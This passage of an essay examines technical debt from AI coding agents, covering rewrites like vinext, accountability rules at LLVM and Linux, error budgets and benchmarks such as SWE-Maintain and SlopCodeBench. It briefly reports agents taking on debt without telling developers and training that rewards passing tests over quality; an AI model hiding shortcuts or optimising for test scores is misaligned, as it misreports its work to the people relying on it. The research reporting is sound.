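A rewrite preserves the behaviour that somebody wrote down or tested. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende cites Hyrum's Law, which says that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what is documented. These can include its speed or the order in which it lists items in a file. The new code also lacks the old code's record of surviving real use. Ayende adds that a rewrite throws away weeks of careful guidance about how the program should behave. Developers can avoid that loss by recording each correction in the specification or a test, but it is serious if the guidance exists only in old transcripts.

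Cloudflare's vinext, a rebuild of Next.js, shows how an unwritten rule can get lost. Faulkner spent about $1,100 on model usage and credits the result to good documentation, a thorough test suite, a solid tool to build on and a capable model. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing. Hacktron, a company that sells security reviews, then examined the code. Its *vinext* (2026) reports 24 problems that its researcher confirmed by hand, some of them minor. Next.js avoids sharing stored responses between users when a request carries login details. Its developers added this rule after problems in real use, but it was in neither the documentation nor the tests. The agents didn't reproduce it, so vinext could show one user's data to another. Cloudflare has since fixed the flaws, and Hacktron notes that first versions written by people are just as fragile.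 PentesterLab (2026) concludes that people who rebuild mature software quickly rebuild only what they can see.

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, raises a related objection to Bun's rewrite in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code could be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had fully reviewed. He has an obvious stake in the argument, but the 19 regressions are evidence for his point, since all of them got past the tests. They don't show that the rewrite was a mistake. Sumner lists 128 bugs from the last Zig version that the new one fixes, although Kelley argues that the same effort on the Zig code could have removed them.

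Developers can reduce this risk by using the old program as the specification. Kling browsed the web with both versions of Ladybird's engine running side by side and compared their output. Chedeau gave both versions of his simulator the same random numbers, so that any difference in a battle revealed a mistake. This catches undocumented behaviour without anyone having to describe it, if the chosen inputs trigger it. It works best for programs that produce predictable output from a given input, and is less useful when the rewrite is meant to change what the program does. It can also preserve old bugs, because the new version has to reproduce them to match the old one.

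### Errors that repeat

When the same agent writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) presents a system that translates whole repositories along with their tests. In one project, the translated program failed 57 tests that people had validated but none that the system had translated itself. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a rival system that compares the finished program with the original and turns every gap into new work. Its translations passed 1,334 tests, while ReCodeAgent's passed 1,129. CodeMeepo also divides the work into stages and checks each one, so comparing the program with the original may not be the only reason it did better.

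Switching to another company's agent may not help much. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on translating test suites from C++ to Rust. The translated suites covered fewer edge cases than the originals 58% of the time, and the three agents got very similar results on most projects. Tests that agents wrote from the finished Rust code alone usually did better. But those tests are based on what the new program does, so they could pass even if the translation had accidentally changed its behaviour.

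Agents can also repeat mistakes that people made years earlier. According to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare's agents reproduced security flaws that Next.js once had. An agent can draw on a flawed design as easily as on a good one, so rerunning it may reproduce the flaw.

### Graham's exceptions

Graham himself makes an exception for architecture. He still advises spending time on it up front, because early choices can have major consequences for security, new features and how many users a program can serve. Much of the work of changing those choices later lies outside the code. If a program has stored a million customer addresses as single lines of text, an agent needs only minutes to regenerate the code that reads them, but somebody still has to split the existing records into street, city and postcode, and decide what to do with those that don't fit. Interfaces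 are also hard to change, because an agent can rename a function throughout its own repository but not in customers' programs. For debt of this kind, R includes moving data and waiting for other people to adapt, and making code easier to produce does little to reduce either.

His other exception is code so tangled that neither the developer nor the agent can reason about it. He wants code with enough structure that an agent can understand what it is changing and prove that it hasn't broken the product, and he recommends repeated AI reviews to keep it that way. This exception limits how long a team can put off repayment, because R can rise while the team waits. Each shortcut that hides what a program is supposed to do makes a later rewrite harder to specify and check, even if the next model can write the replacement in an afternoon.

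## The case that agents need more outside discipline: no career, no craft, no memory of the work

Easy repairs only help if somebody decides to make them. Programmers often make them without a manager asking, because they want to advance their careers, meet their own standards or make their future work easier. A coding agent has none of these reasons. People who hold the third view of agent debt conclude that organisations need more rules and checks for agents than for staff, to replace this self-restraint. How much those rules and checks must replace depends on how well careers, craft and memory restrain people, and on what agents have instead.

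### Careers reward visible work

Careers affect how programmers work, at least where employers can see the results. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (2024) followed some 22,900 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared developers whose reasons to impress employers arose at different times, and found evidence that career concerns lead people to contribute more. Contributors also do more visible work as a job search approaches, according to research summarised in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026).

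A programmer who expects an employer to read her code has a reason to keep it tidy, but also a reason to include whatever an employer will notice. *Résumé-Driven Development* (Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 591 people who build software or hire those who do. Among the software professionals, 82% believed that using fashionable technologies at work made them more attractive to employers, and 60% of those who hire said that trends influenced their job offers. A programmer who adds a fashionable framework that the project doesn't need can list it on her résumé, while her colleagues have to maintain it. Employers do little to correct this. *Carrot and Stick approaches when managing Technical Debt* (2020), which drew on a survey of 258 practitioners and 32 interviews, found that companies sometimes encourage people to keep debt down but seldom reward them for it or penalise them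 for failing.

People can also leave before their shortcuts cause problems. The factory team in Austin's case counted on something similar, and a promotion or a new job gives the same protection. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research that used eight measures of the organisation behind a program to predict which parts of it would fail. One measure was the number of engineers who had worked on a part and since left the company. The predictions had a precision of 86% and were better than those based on the code's complexity or how often it changed, although this doesn't isolate the effect of people leaving.

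Austin's penalties for reporting a delay (C) and for taking a shortcut (Q₁) are both zero for an agent, so under his model it has no reason to prefer either. Its behaviour depends instead on its training and instructions. Training can create its own bias, because a score based on tests rewards a working feature much as a launch-day promotion does.

The people who direct agents still have careers, though. According to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, companies including Meta and Uber track engineers' use of AI tokens in performance reviews, which pushes engineers to use the tools heavily regardless of the effect on quality. In Austin's model, the developer knew about the shortcut she was hiding from her manager, but an engineer who merges agent code without reading it can benefit from a shortcut that neither the engineer nor the manager knows about.

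### Standards without a profession

Some programmers write clean code even when nobody will check it. *The peril of laziness lost* (Cantrill, 2026) traces this to what Larry Wall, the creator of Perl, called the virtue of laziness. Programmers have limited time, so they think hard about how to avoid doing the same work twice, and they end up with simpler programs that other people can build on. Cantrill argues that work takes a language model no effort, so it will keep adding layers that a person would find too tiresome to write or live with.

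Cantrill's example is Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. Cantrill compares this with DTrace, an analysis tool that has about 60,000 lines in total. A software engineer who examined Tan's website found that loading it once downloaded several sets of test code, a sample application, a text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. Cantrill accepts that all of this can be fixed. It is also one person's project, and it reflects what Tan was willing to publish as much as what agents write.

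Programmers have other reasons to care. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes the "buzz" he gets when a good set of abstractions makes a difficulty disappear. *The Type to Take Out a Loan?* (2023) cites research showing that developers generally dislike taking on technical debt and find it psychologically taxing. Unlike career incentives, these feelings can restrain a programmer who is about to change jobs.

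Cantrill is right that an agent doesn't bear the cost of extra work, but the customer pays for the tokens it uses. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Claude Code used fewer tokens on cleaner code. An organisation can therefore impose the limit that the agent lacks. Zechner suggests capping the amount of code agents generate each day at what the team can review. He thinks human slowness used to provide this limit, because even a person who makes frequent mistakes can add only so many in a day.

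Standards also have to pass from one person to another. Zechner says that people repeat a mistake a few times and then learn, because someone shouts at them or because they want to improve. Osmani's *The Intent Debt* (2026) describes newcomers picking up a team's ways from hallway conversations, review comments and stories about past incidents. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, bars contributors from using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", because these are there for newcomers to learn from. It also warns that passing a reviewer's comments to a language model doesn't help anyone grow. A project that gave all its small jobs to agents would save time now but train fewer people who could later judge the agents' work.

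An agent draws instead on its training data, which contains good and bad code, on its instructions, and on the surrounding code, whose patterns it tends to copy. It may be able to explain more design principles than anyone on the team and still not apply them when the task doesn't require them. A correction in a shared instruction file has an advantage over one made in conversation because it reaches every session that loads the file. Zechner agrees that this can work for particular kinds of error, but somebody has to notice the error first.

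Human developers don't set a very high standard either. Zechner says large companies' codebases reach the same state he fears agents will produce, because the pain is spread over so many people that no one feels enough of it to act. He thinks this takes years with people but can take weeks with two people and a set of agents. Zabardast and colleagues also cite research suggesting that developers are more inclined to add debt to a system that already has some. If this is right, craft mostly slows the growth of debt, and losing that craft matters more as the volume of code rises.

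### Inheriting code without the reasons

Programmers often clean up after themselves. Some evidence comes from self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcuts that programmers flag in comments such as "temporary hack, fix later". *Wait For It* (2019) summarises a study in which developers removed most of this debt, and often removed their own. The median time to removal ranged from 18 to 172 days. These figures cover only shortcuts that somebody admitted to, and they don't show whether people fix their own because they expect to suffer from them or because they remember where they are. An agent in a new session neither expects to suffer from its earlier shortcuts nor remembers where they are.

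The same model may work on a module for longer than any programmer would, so in one sense an agent has to live with its own code. But it doesn't remember its earlier work. As willowbl00 (2026) writes in *Agents and Acquiring Debt*, "Every agent is the new hire on day one, forever." An agent can work out what the code does, but not which alternatives the team rejected, or why. A commentary from O'Reilly compares agent code to legacy code, where the original developers have left and nobody remembers the overall structure. The Linux kernel's guide for contributors, *AI Coding Assistants*, recommends that an agent that finds a bug write the fix in the same session, because the reasoning that led it to the bug is still in its context and the fix will generally be better.

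Osmani calls the missing record of goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt". Suppose a program waits 300 milliseconds before responding to typing. The number might be a deliberate design decision, the result of a measurement, or a value a programmer entered once and never revisited. An agent can offer a plausible explanation but can't recover the real one from the code. Similarly, if an agent fixes a bug by deleting a check, nobody can tell whether the check was protecting something.

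Human teams pay for lost reasons now and then, mostly when someone joins or leaves. With agents, Osmani argues, the bill arrives in every session. This gives writing things down its own break-even rule. Let w be the cost of recording a reason, c the cost of working without it, and m the number of later sessions that need it. Recording pays when

m × c > w.

If a note takes ten minutes to write and its absence wastes two minutes per session, writing it saves time overall from the sixth session on. A human team might take years to hire six people who need the note, while a team with 20 agents could run six sessions that need it in a morning.

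TechTarget's *Vibe slop in coding* reports a case where c was much larger. At a company called Pearl, an AI reviewer approved a change that cut the number of sales leads some experts received from five a day to two. The AI had flagged several smaller problems in the code, but it had no information that five a day was a contractual guarantee. A human reviewer in their first week would probably have missed this too, though someone who had once dealt with a complaint about it might have caught it. willowbl00 points out that human folklore was never reliable either, because the person who knew the reason had often left.

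### What written records restore

Some agents keep information between tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that agents built for benchmarks, such as SWE-agent and OpenHands, treat every task as independent. Agents built for everyday work usually keep something from earlier sessions. Cline and Gemini CLI save rules they have learned, Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode stores whole sessions, including every message and tool output. Experiments with benchmark agents may therefore exaggerate how much a working developer's agent forgets.

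A complete record doesn't make the reasons for a decision easy to find. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) points out that a decision often develops over several sessions, so no single transcript contains the explanation. The paper tested a system that could look up the structure of the code, retrieve past sessions, or combine material from many sessions into an account of a decision. Each method worked best for a different kind of question, and only the third could reconstruct why a decision had been made. Adding past sessions to the prompt without first checking their relevance made the results worse.

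According to *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026), ordinary notes may also fail to show whether a line is a firm constraint or a lesson from a single incident, whether it still applies, or which later decision replaced it. Agents may then act on an obsolete note, as they did in the experiments with out-of-date instruction files.

A decision log addresses much of this. Each entry records what the team decided, why, and what it rejected, ideally on the day of the decision. Osmani thinks agents have removed the old excuse that logs take too long to write, and willowbl00 suggests having an agent draft the entry while the discussion is fresh. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a programming assistant that ties each decision to a specification of the behavior it requires, so programmers can check the code against their intentions. Pearl could have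 used a test that fails when an expert receives fewer than five leads, which would have worked even if no reviewer had heard of the contract.

But somebody would have had to think to write that test. Plans and logs miss what people consider too obvious to mention, and the many small choices that come up only while writing the code. Osmani concedes that a specification detailed enough to cover them all would amount to the program itself, so he advises recording the reasons behind choices where a mistake would have serious consequences. Some choices have no real reason behind them to record. If a team asks why two services communicate through a queue and the answer is that an agent suggested it and it seemed fine, a well-written entry added afterwards would only make the choice look more deliberate than it was.

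### Making a person answerable

Ownership and on-call duty restrain people by making them bear the consequences of bad code. Neither works on an agent, so organisations have tried to make a person bear the consequences instead. *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* (Rudra, 2026) reports that LLVM adopted such a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the code. Contributors must read everything a model has written before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval.

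The Linux kernel has a similar rule, which shipped with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that the contributor has the right to submit it. Agents may not add this line. A person has to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer writes that every pull request at the company has a named human owner.

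Most developers seem to agree that they are accountable for a coding agent's mistakes. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, and nearly all of those who answered the question held developers accountable. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, so the sample isn't representative. The agent users in the survey shared more of the work with agents than did four early adopters whose 2025 articles the paper analysed, but they kept all of the accountability.

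Amazon's case is less clear. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, after a series of outages, the company would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement and said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. TechTarget cites a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, that AI-assisted changes contributed to two outages, one of which led to an estimated 6.3 million lost orders.

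Research on human teams suggests that naming an owner isn't enough. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025), a review, cites the view that a team's ownership of code is "not simply a decree, but rather a feeling". It also describes a study in which components had fewer failures when their main contributor had made a larger share of the changes. The number of minor contributors, each with less than 5% of the changes, predicted failures better. According to the review, the overall link between ownership and faults is still unclear.

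Zabardast and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of agents, where the team that owns a component isn't the one doing the work. They followed ten components of a financial software system for three years, measuring each week how much of the work came from the official owners and how much debt SonarQube found per line. In four components, debt was significantly lower when the owners did more of the work. After the company split the owning team in two, the same pattern held in three components, but in five, debt was higher when the owners did more of the work. This is weak evidence, from a single company, that owners need to be close to the code.

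Agents could reduce the amount of code an owner writes to almost nothing. But Zabardast and colleagues counted reviewing as a contribution, and they cite research in which developers who had done little writing or reviewing of a module were more likely to be associated with faults after release. An owner may therefore be able to make up for not writing the code by reading it closely, though agents leave little time for this. If an engineer is answerable for 50 changes a day and can read only ten, she will be blamed for problems in the other 40 without having had any control over them.

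Owners also need the power to act. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make says every important AI workflow should have a named owner who must be able to change or suspend it. If owners lack that power or the time to use it, their names on pull requests are mainly useful for assigning blame.

### Who gets woken up

On-call duty is easier to transfer than authorship. RunLLM has published an argument that the person on call should be the one who specified the change, reviewed the agent's output and defined the tests. That person didn't write the faulty line but requested the feature and accepted the result, so a bad night on call gives them a reason to write better instructions and tests.

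At Anthropic, however, an agent, Claude, now monitors the systems that build and test the company's code and is the first to respond when they fail. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It follows written rules about when to wake somebody. For example, it might page the engineer if more than 2% of operations fail for over five minutes outside a planned release, and otherwise leave a note for the morning. People stay on call, and they review and merge the fixes. Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who built the system, writes that it has taken over the after-hours disruptions and left him more time for long-term architectural work.

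This could weaken the lesson that on-call duty is meant to teach. A fault that wakes an engineer three times in a week is likely to get a permanent repair, but if an agent quietly handles it each time, it may not bother anyone enough to prompt one. As a written substitute, Malhotra's team has Claude record the cause, the fix and any useful warning in a file called lessons.md after each incident, and agents read the file at the start of every new investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the agent's standing instructions. Agents that write new features would also need to load the file before it could stop them from causing the same failure again.

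### Error budgets stop the release, whoever wrote the code

An error budget doesn't require anyone to feel responsible. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how one works at Google. A service with a target of handling 99.9% of requests successfully has a budget of 0.1%, or 1,000 errors for every million requests in a four-week period. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. A release freeze delays an agent's pull request just as it delays a person's. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written analysis and at least one top-priority repair. The policy states that it is not a punishment.

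Faster coding makes the budget harder to keep. Let N be the number of changes released in the period, f the share that cause a failure, d the average number of errors per failure, and B the budget. The service stays within it when

N × f × d ≤ B.

Organisations are aiming for up to four times as much output from AI coding tools, according to *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues). If N quadruples, f × d has to fall to a quarter. The software company Honeycomb releases about 70 pull requests a day and has to reverse or rework one to three of them (Fong Jones, 2026, *Scaling from 30 to 70 PRs a day*). Over 20 working days, that makes 20 to 60 bad changes. If all of them reached users, a budget of 1,000 errors would allow an average of 50 errors per bad change at the lower rate and about 17 at the higher one.

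Honeycomb tries to keep d small. It releases roughly every hour, so it can release corrections quickly, and it puts risky agent-written work behind feature flags, switches that can turn off one change without removing the others. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, going back to the last good version can also remove security patches and bug fixes released since.

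Google also uses the error budget to limit what agents do to running services. Before an agent acts, software assesses the risk, taking into account how much of the budget is left, what else is being released and the time of day. If the risk is too high, a person must approve the action. These checks apply to every action, however confidently the agent explains it.

The error budget still depends on people when there is a dispute. A manager with an impatient customer has a reason to argue for an exception, and Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer. The budget also measures only failures, so it can't catch code debt until the debt starts causing outages. A duplicated function that works uses none of the budget, however much it slows later changes.

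### Debt registers for workers who forget

A debt register can cover the working code that an error budget misses. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) examined 152 items of debt that developers had logged in two open-source projects, Hadoop and Camel. Developers had repaid 109 (72%). The person who created the debt did 44% of the repayments, the person who identified it did 48%, and everyone else did 8%. People may log mainly the debt they already intend to fix, so the register may not be the reason the repayment rate was high.

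These figures are a reason to worry that agents' shortcuts will go unfixed. The session that took the shortcut and the session that noticed it have both ended, so every later session is like the people who had done neither, and they made 8% of the repayments. A register can tell a new session about the debt, but a team also has to assign someone to repay it.

A register can be useful even before anyone repays the debt. An entry naming all three copies of Kakkar's interface code might have kept his agent from editing only one of them, which would have reduced the interest without reducing the principal. But the agent has to see the entry in time. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes a log of issues, attempted fixes and decisions in which a new decision can formally supersede an old one. The harness checks the log when the agent is about to act, so the agent doesn't have to choose to read it.

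Teams will probably need to review a debt register more often when agents write the code. *Wait For It* cites research in which self-admitted debt survived for an average of more than 1,000 commits. At the mid-2026 rate of Bun's bot, 1,000 commits take about two days. At that rate, tens of thousands of changes could build on a shortcut before a quarterly review, so it makes more sense to schedule reviews by the number of changes to the affected code.

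The register can list only what someone has recognised as a shortcut. A programmer who takes a shortcut to meet a deadline usually knows it and could write it down. According to willowbl00, agents often take on debt without telling anyone, and the developer ends up with debt they never agreed to. A team could require agents to log their shortcuts before finishing a task, but the log would miss a function that an agent duplicated because its search didn't find the original.

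## Does agent-written code make later work harder?

A shortcut that nobody logs is technical debt only if it makes a later change harder, and this is the first point on which the three views differ. If the analogy holds, an agent should do worse when it builds on agents' code than on cleaner code from developers. If debt matters less than it used to, the difference should be small. If agents need more outside discipline, their code should get worse over a long series of changes, because an agent in one session has no reason to make the next session easier.

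Agents' code can hinder later work through code debt and inherited test failures. Code debt is structure that makes working code harder to build on, such as Kakkar's three copies of the same interface code. An inherited test failure is a test of earlier behaviour that already fails when the next task starts. Suppose an agent adds a date filter to a sales report and breaks the total at the bottom. In the next session, an agent asked to add a chart starts with the wrong total and no instruction to fix it. Refactoring reduces code debt, but by definition it doesn't change the program's behaviour, so it can't repair the total. That repair requires a test that catches the mistake and someone to act on it.

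### One task, two starting points

The October 2026 paper *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* separates these two costs with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 open-source Python projects. Each episode has three real maintenance tasks from one project's history, in their original order. Agents get a short written instruction for each task and never see the tests used to score their work.

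An agent does the second and third tasks twice. One run starts from the code as the project's developers left it after the earlier tasks, and the other starts from the agent's own earlier changes. The instruction, model, tools, limits and tests stay the same, and every task begins in a fresh session, so only the starting code differs. The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and kept an episode only if, after each change, the code passed all the tests up to that point, except tests of behaviour the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do.

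One example comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, the text files that list which lines a change adds and removes. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the string into lines, which dropped the characters that mark the end of each line, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used their wrapper and passed. When it started from its own code, it had no memory of the first session, but it found the line-splitting logic, reused it and failed for the same reason.

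The researchers tested five coding systems, each with two models, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier code. All ten combinations of system and model did worse, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction, so chance differences between runs are an unlikely explanation. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

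A stricter measure requires all the earlier tests to pass as well. By this measure, 346 tasks succeeded only from the developers' code and 66 only from the agent's own, a difference of

(346 − 66) / 1,996 ≈ 14.0 percentage points.

The researchers then split the pairs according to whether the agent's own starting code passed the earlier tests:

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
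|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Own code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Own code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Own code passes, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The whole disadvantage comes from pairs where the agent's code already failed earlier tests. Part of it follows from the definition, because a run meets the stricter measure only if the agent also repairs a failure it wasn't told about. But agents in this group also solved the new task 7.6 points less often. Where the agent's code passed the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This interval rules out a disadvantage of more than about half a point for tasks like these.

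### How much debt could build up

Many of the inherited failures were unfinished work rather than shortcuts. When agents continued from their own code, they solved between 14% and 53% of the first tasks, so a large share of second tasks followed a failed first one. In 28% of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. In another 26%, the tests failed because of missing or mismatched names, which may only mean that the agent chose different names from the developers. But the effect isn't limited to those cases, since agents also solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

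The benchmark also hid the tests, which a team would normally keep in the repository. An agent that can run the earlier tests has a chance to fix a failure in the session that caused it, so the loss would probably be smaller than 14 points for a team with a good test suite.

Code debt, by contrast, had little room to build up. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change touched 17 lines outside the tests. If the agents' changes were about the same size, then by the third task they would make up roughly

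2 × 17 / 1,744 ≈ 2%

of a typical project. SWE-Maintain therefore shows that a small amount of agent-written code does the next agent no measurable harm if it works. A project that agents have been extending for a year could be quite different. The tasks in the passing group were also easier, since agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of them, against 23.7% in the failing group. Poor structure might matter most on the hard tasks, and most of those ended up in the failing group.

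Another episode shows that code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, work under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 had. The developers defined replacements once for the whole file, but the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definitions, so on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version, in code unrelated to that task. This is code debt, but the benchmark probably exaggerates the harm, because developers working on the agent's version would have found the missing names as soon as they ran their new code.

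The researchers also checked whether properties of an agent's earlier change, such as its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it, predicted whether it would hinder the next task. None did, although there were only 36 such cases to learn from. Earlier changes tended to help when they had already touched the functions the next task needed.

### Differences that the tests miss

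Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a disadvantage to building on agents' code even when it passed the existing tests. They started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the contents of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept only the rewrites that passed the tests of existing behaviour without already solving the original task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once on the rewrite and once on the developers' original code.

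The comparison covered four models, all older than those in SWE-Maintain. Success was lower on the rewrites in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with long edits across several files. Averaged over the models, success fell by 8.2 points on refactoring tasks and by about 4 on bug fixes. The individual figures are rough because each model had one attempt per task and one benchmark contributed only 16 tasks.

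The agent's changes to how the code checked its input or handled errors predicted which tasks would fail, but the complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the developers' function reported an error. Among tasks that succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the developers' version were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. A language model examined the failures that followed these changes and attributed about a fifth of them to the change.

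These differences fall somewhere between code debt and inherited test failures. The code already behaves differently in a case that nobody tested, and a more thorough test would have exposed this immediately, but the code isn't necessarily harder to read or edit. This may partly explain why SWE-Maintain didn't find that agent-written code made later work harder, while Patel and colleagues did. Several of their tasks came from large professional codebases, where other code is more likely to rely on undocumented behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the models saw the developers' code for these projects during training, which might make that code easier for them to work with regardless of its quality.

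### Longer sequences

Structural problems may need more than two changes to become serious. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend each one over three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. Agents start each checkpoint in a fresh session and cannot see the tests. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the structure and must then build on it. One program, a code search tool, starts with Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have a lot to rewrite.

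Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions it makes. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

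Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 36 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 8 = 96, and the small ones have 4 × 6 = 24 each, or 96 together, so erosion is 50%. An agent now adds a feature by putting eight more decisions and 36 more lines into the large function. Its mass rises to 20 × 10 = 200, and erosion becomes

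200 / (200 + 96) ≈ 68%.

Suppose the agent had instead put the feature into two new functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 5. Each function would have added a mass of 20, and erosion would have fallen to 96 / 232 ≈ 41%. The program would do the same thing in both cases.

Verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines.

Each line counts once. If a 1,000-line program has 200 lines that match one of the benchmark's 137 patterns and 150 duplicate lines, with 50 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 300 / 1,000 = 30%.

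Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical ways. Instructions to avoid such habits lowered the starting levels but mostly did not stop the code from getting worse.

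Human projects decline too, but more slowly. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from the history of each:

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per checkpoint | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
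| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates aren't directly comparable, because a checkpoint in a human repository is a sampled commit in a project that may be many years old, while an agent's checkpoint adds a batch of features to a new program. The verbosity score also favours people somewhat, because the researchers designed its patterns to catch wasteful code that agents write. The difference in average erosion is harder to dismiss. It doesn't seem to come from comparing agents only with famous, well-kept projects, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33.

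### What erosion costs the next agent

Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether erosion predicted the share of tests passed and the cost at the next checkpoint. Its correlation with the share of tests passed was practically zero (−0.018). Its correlation with cost was 0.167, so erosion accounted for only about 3% of the variation in cost (0.167² ≈ 0.028). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for tests passed and 0.502 for cost. The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start. But by then the program was larger and the requirements had changed, and no agent attempted the same checkpoint from cleaner code, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from poor structure.

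The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. SWE-Maintain isolates the effect of building on agents' code, but over short sequences in mostly small projects, where structure had little time to decline. SlopCodeBench gives structure time to decline but doesn't isolate how that affects later work. Neither found that poor structure makes the next agent much more likely to fail. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment is consistent with this, since their agent passed about as many tests on the messier code and mainly used more tokens. These results suggest that, for agents, poor structure mostly makes the work more expensive, while broken behaviour causes failures. Researchers could test this over longer sequences by running each late SlopCodeBench checkpoint twice, once from the agent's own code and once from a refactored version that behaves the same.

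Broken behaviour also seems to be the main problem in longer sequences on real projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents take seven open-source projects through 98 milestones, each a group of related commits that serve one development goal. The best overall score was about 38%, compared with over 80% for leading models on isolated tasks. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate but broke earlier ones faster than they fixed them. Those errors spread to later milestones that depended on the broken parts, until progress stalled. The drop in scores can't all be attributed to inherited code, because later milestones may also be harder in themselves. Only paired runs like those in SWE-Maintain can separate the two effects.

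### What happens to code after people accept it

In the experiments, agents built on whatever the previous session produced. In real projects, somebody usually decides whether to merge an agent's work, and both people and agents maintain it afterwards. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and what that commit was for.

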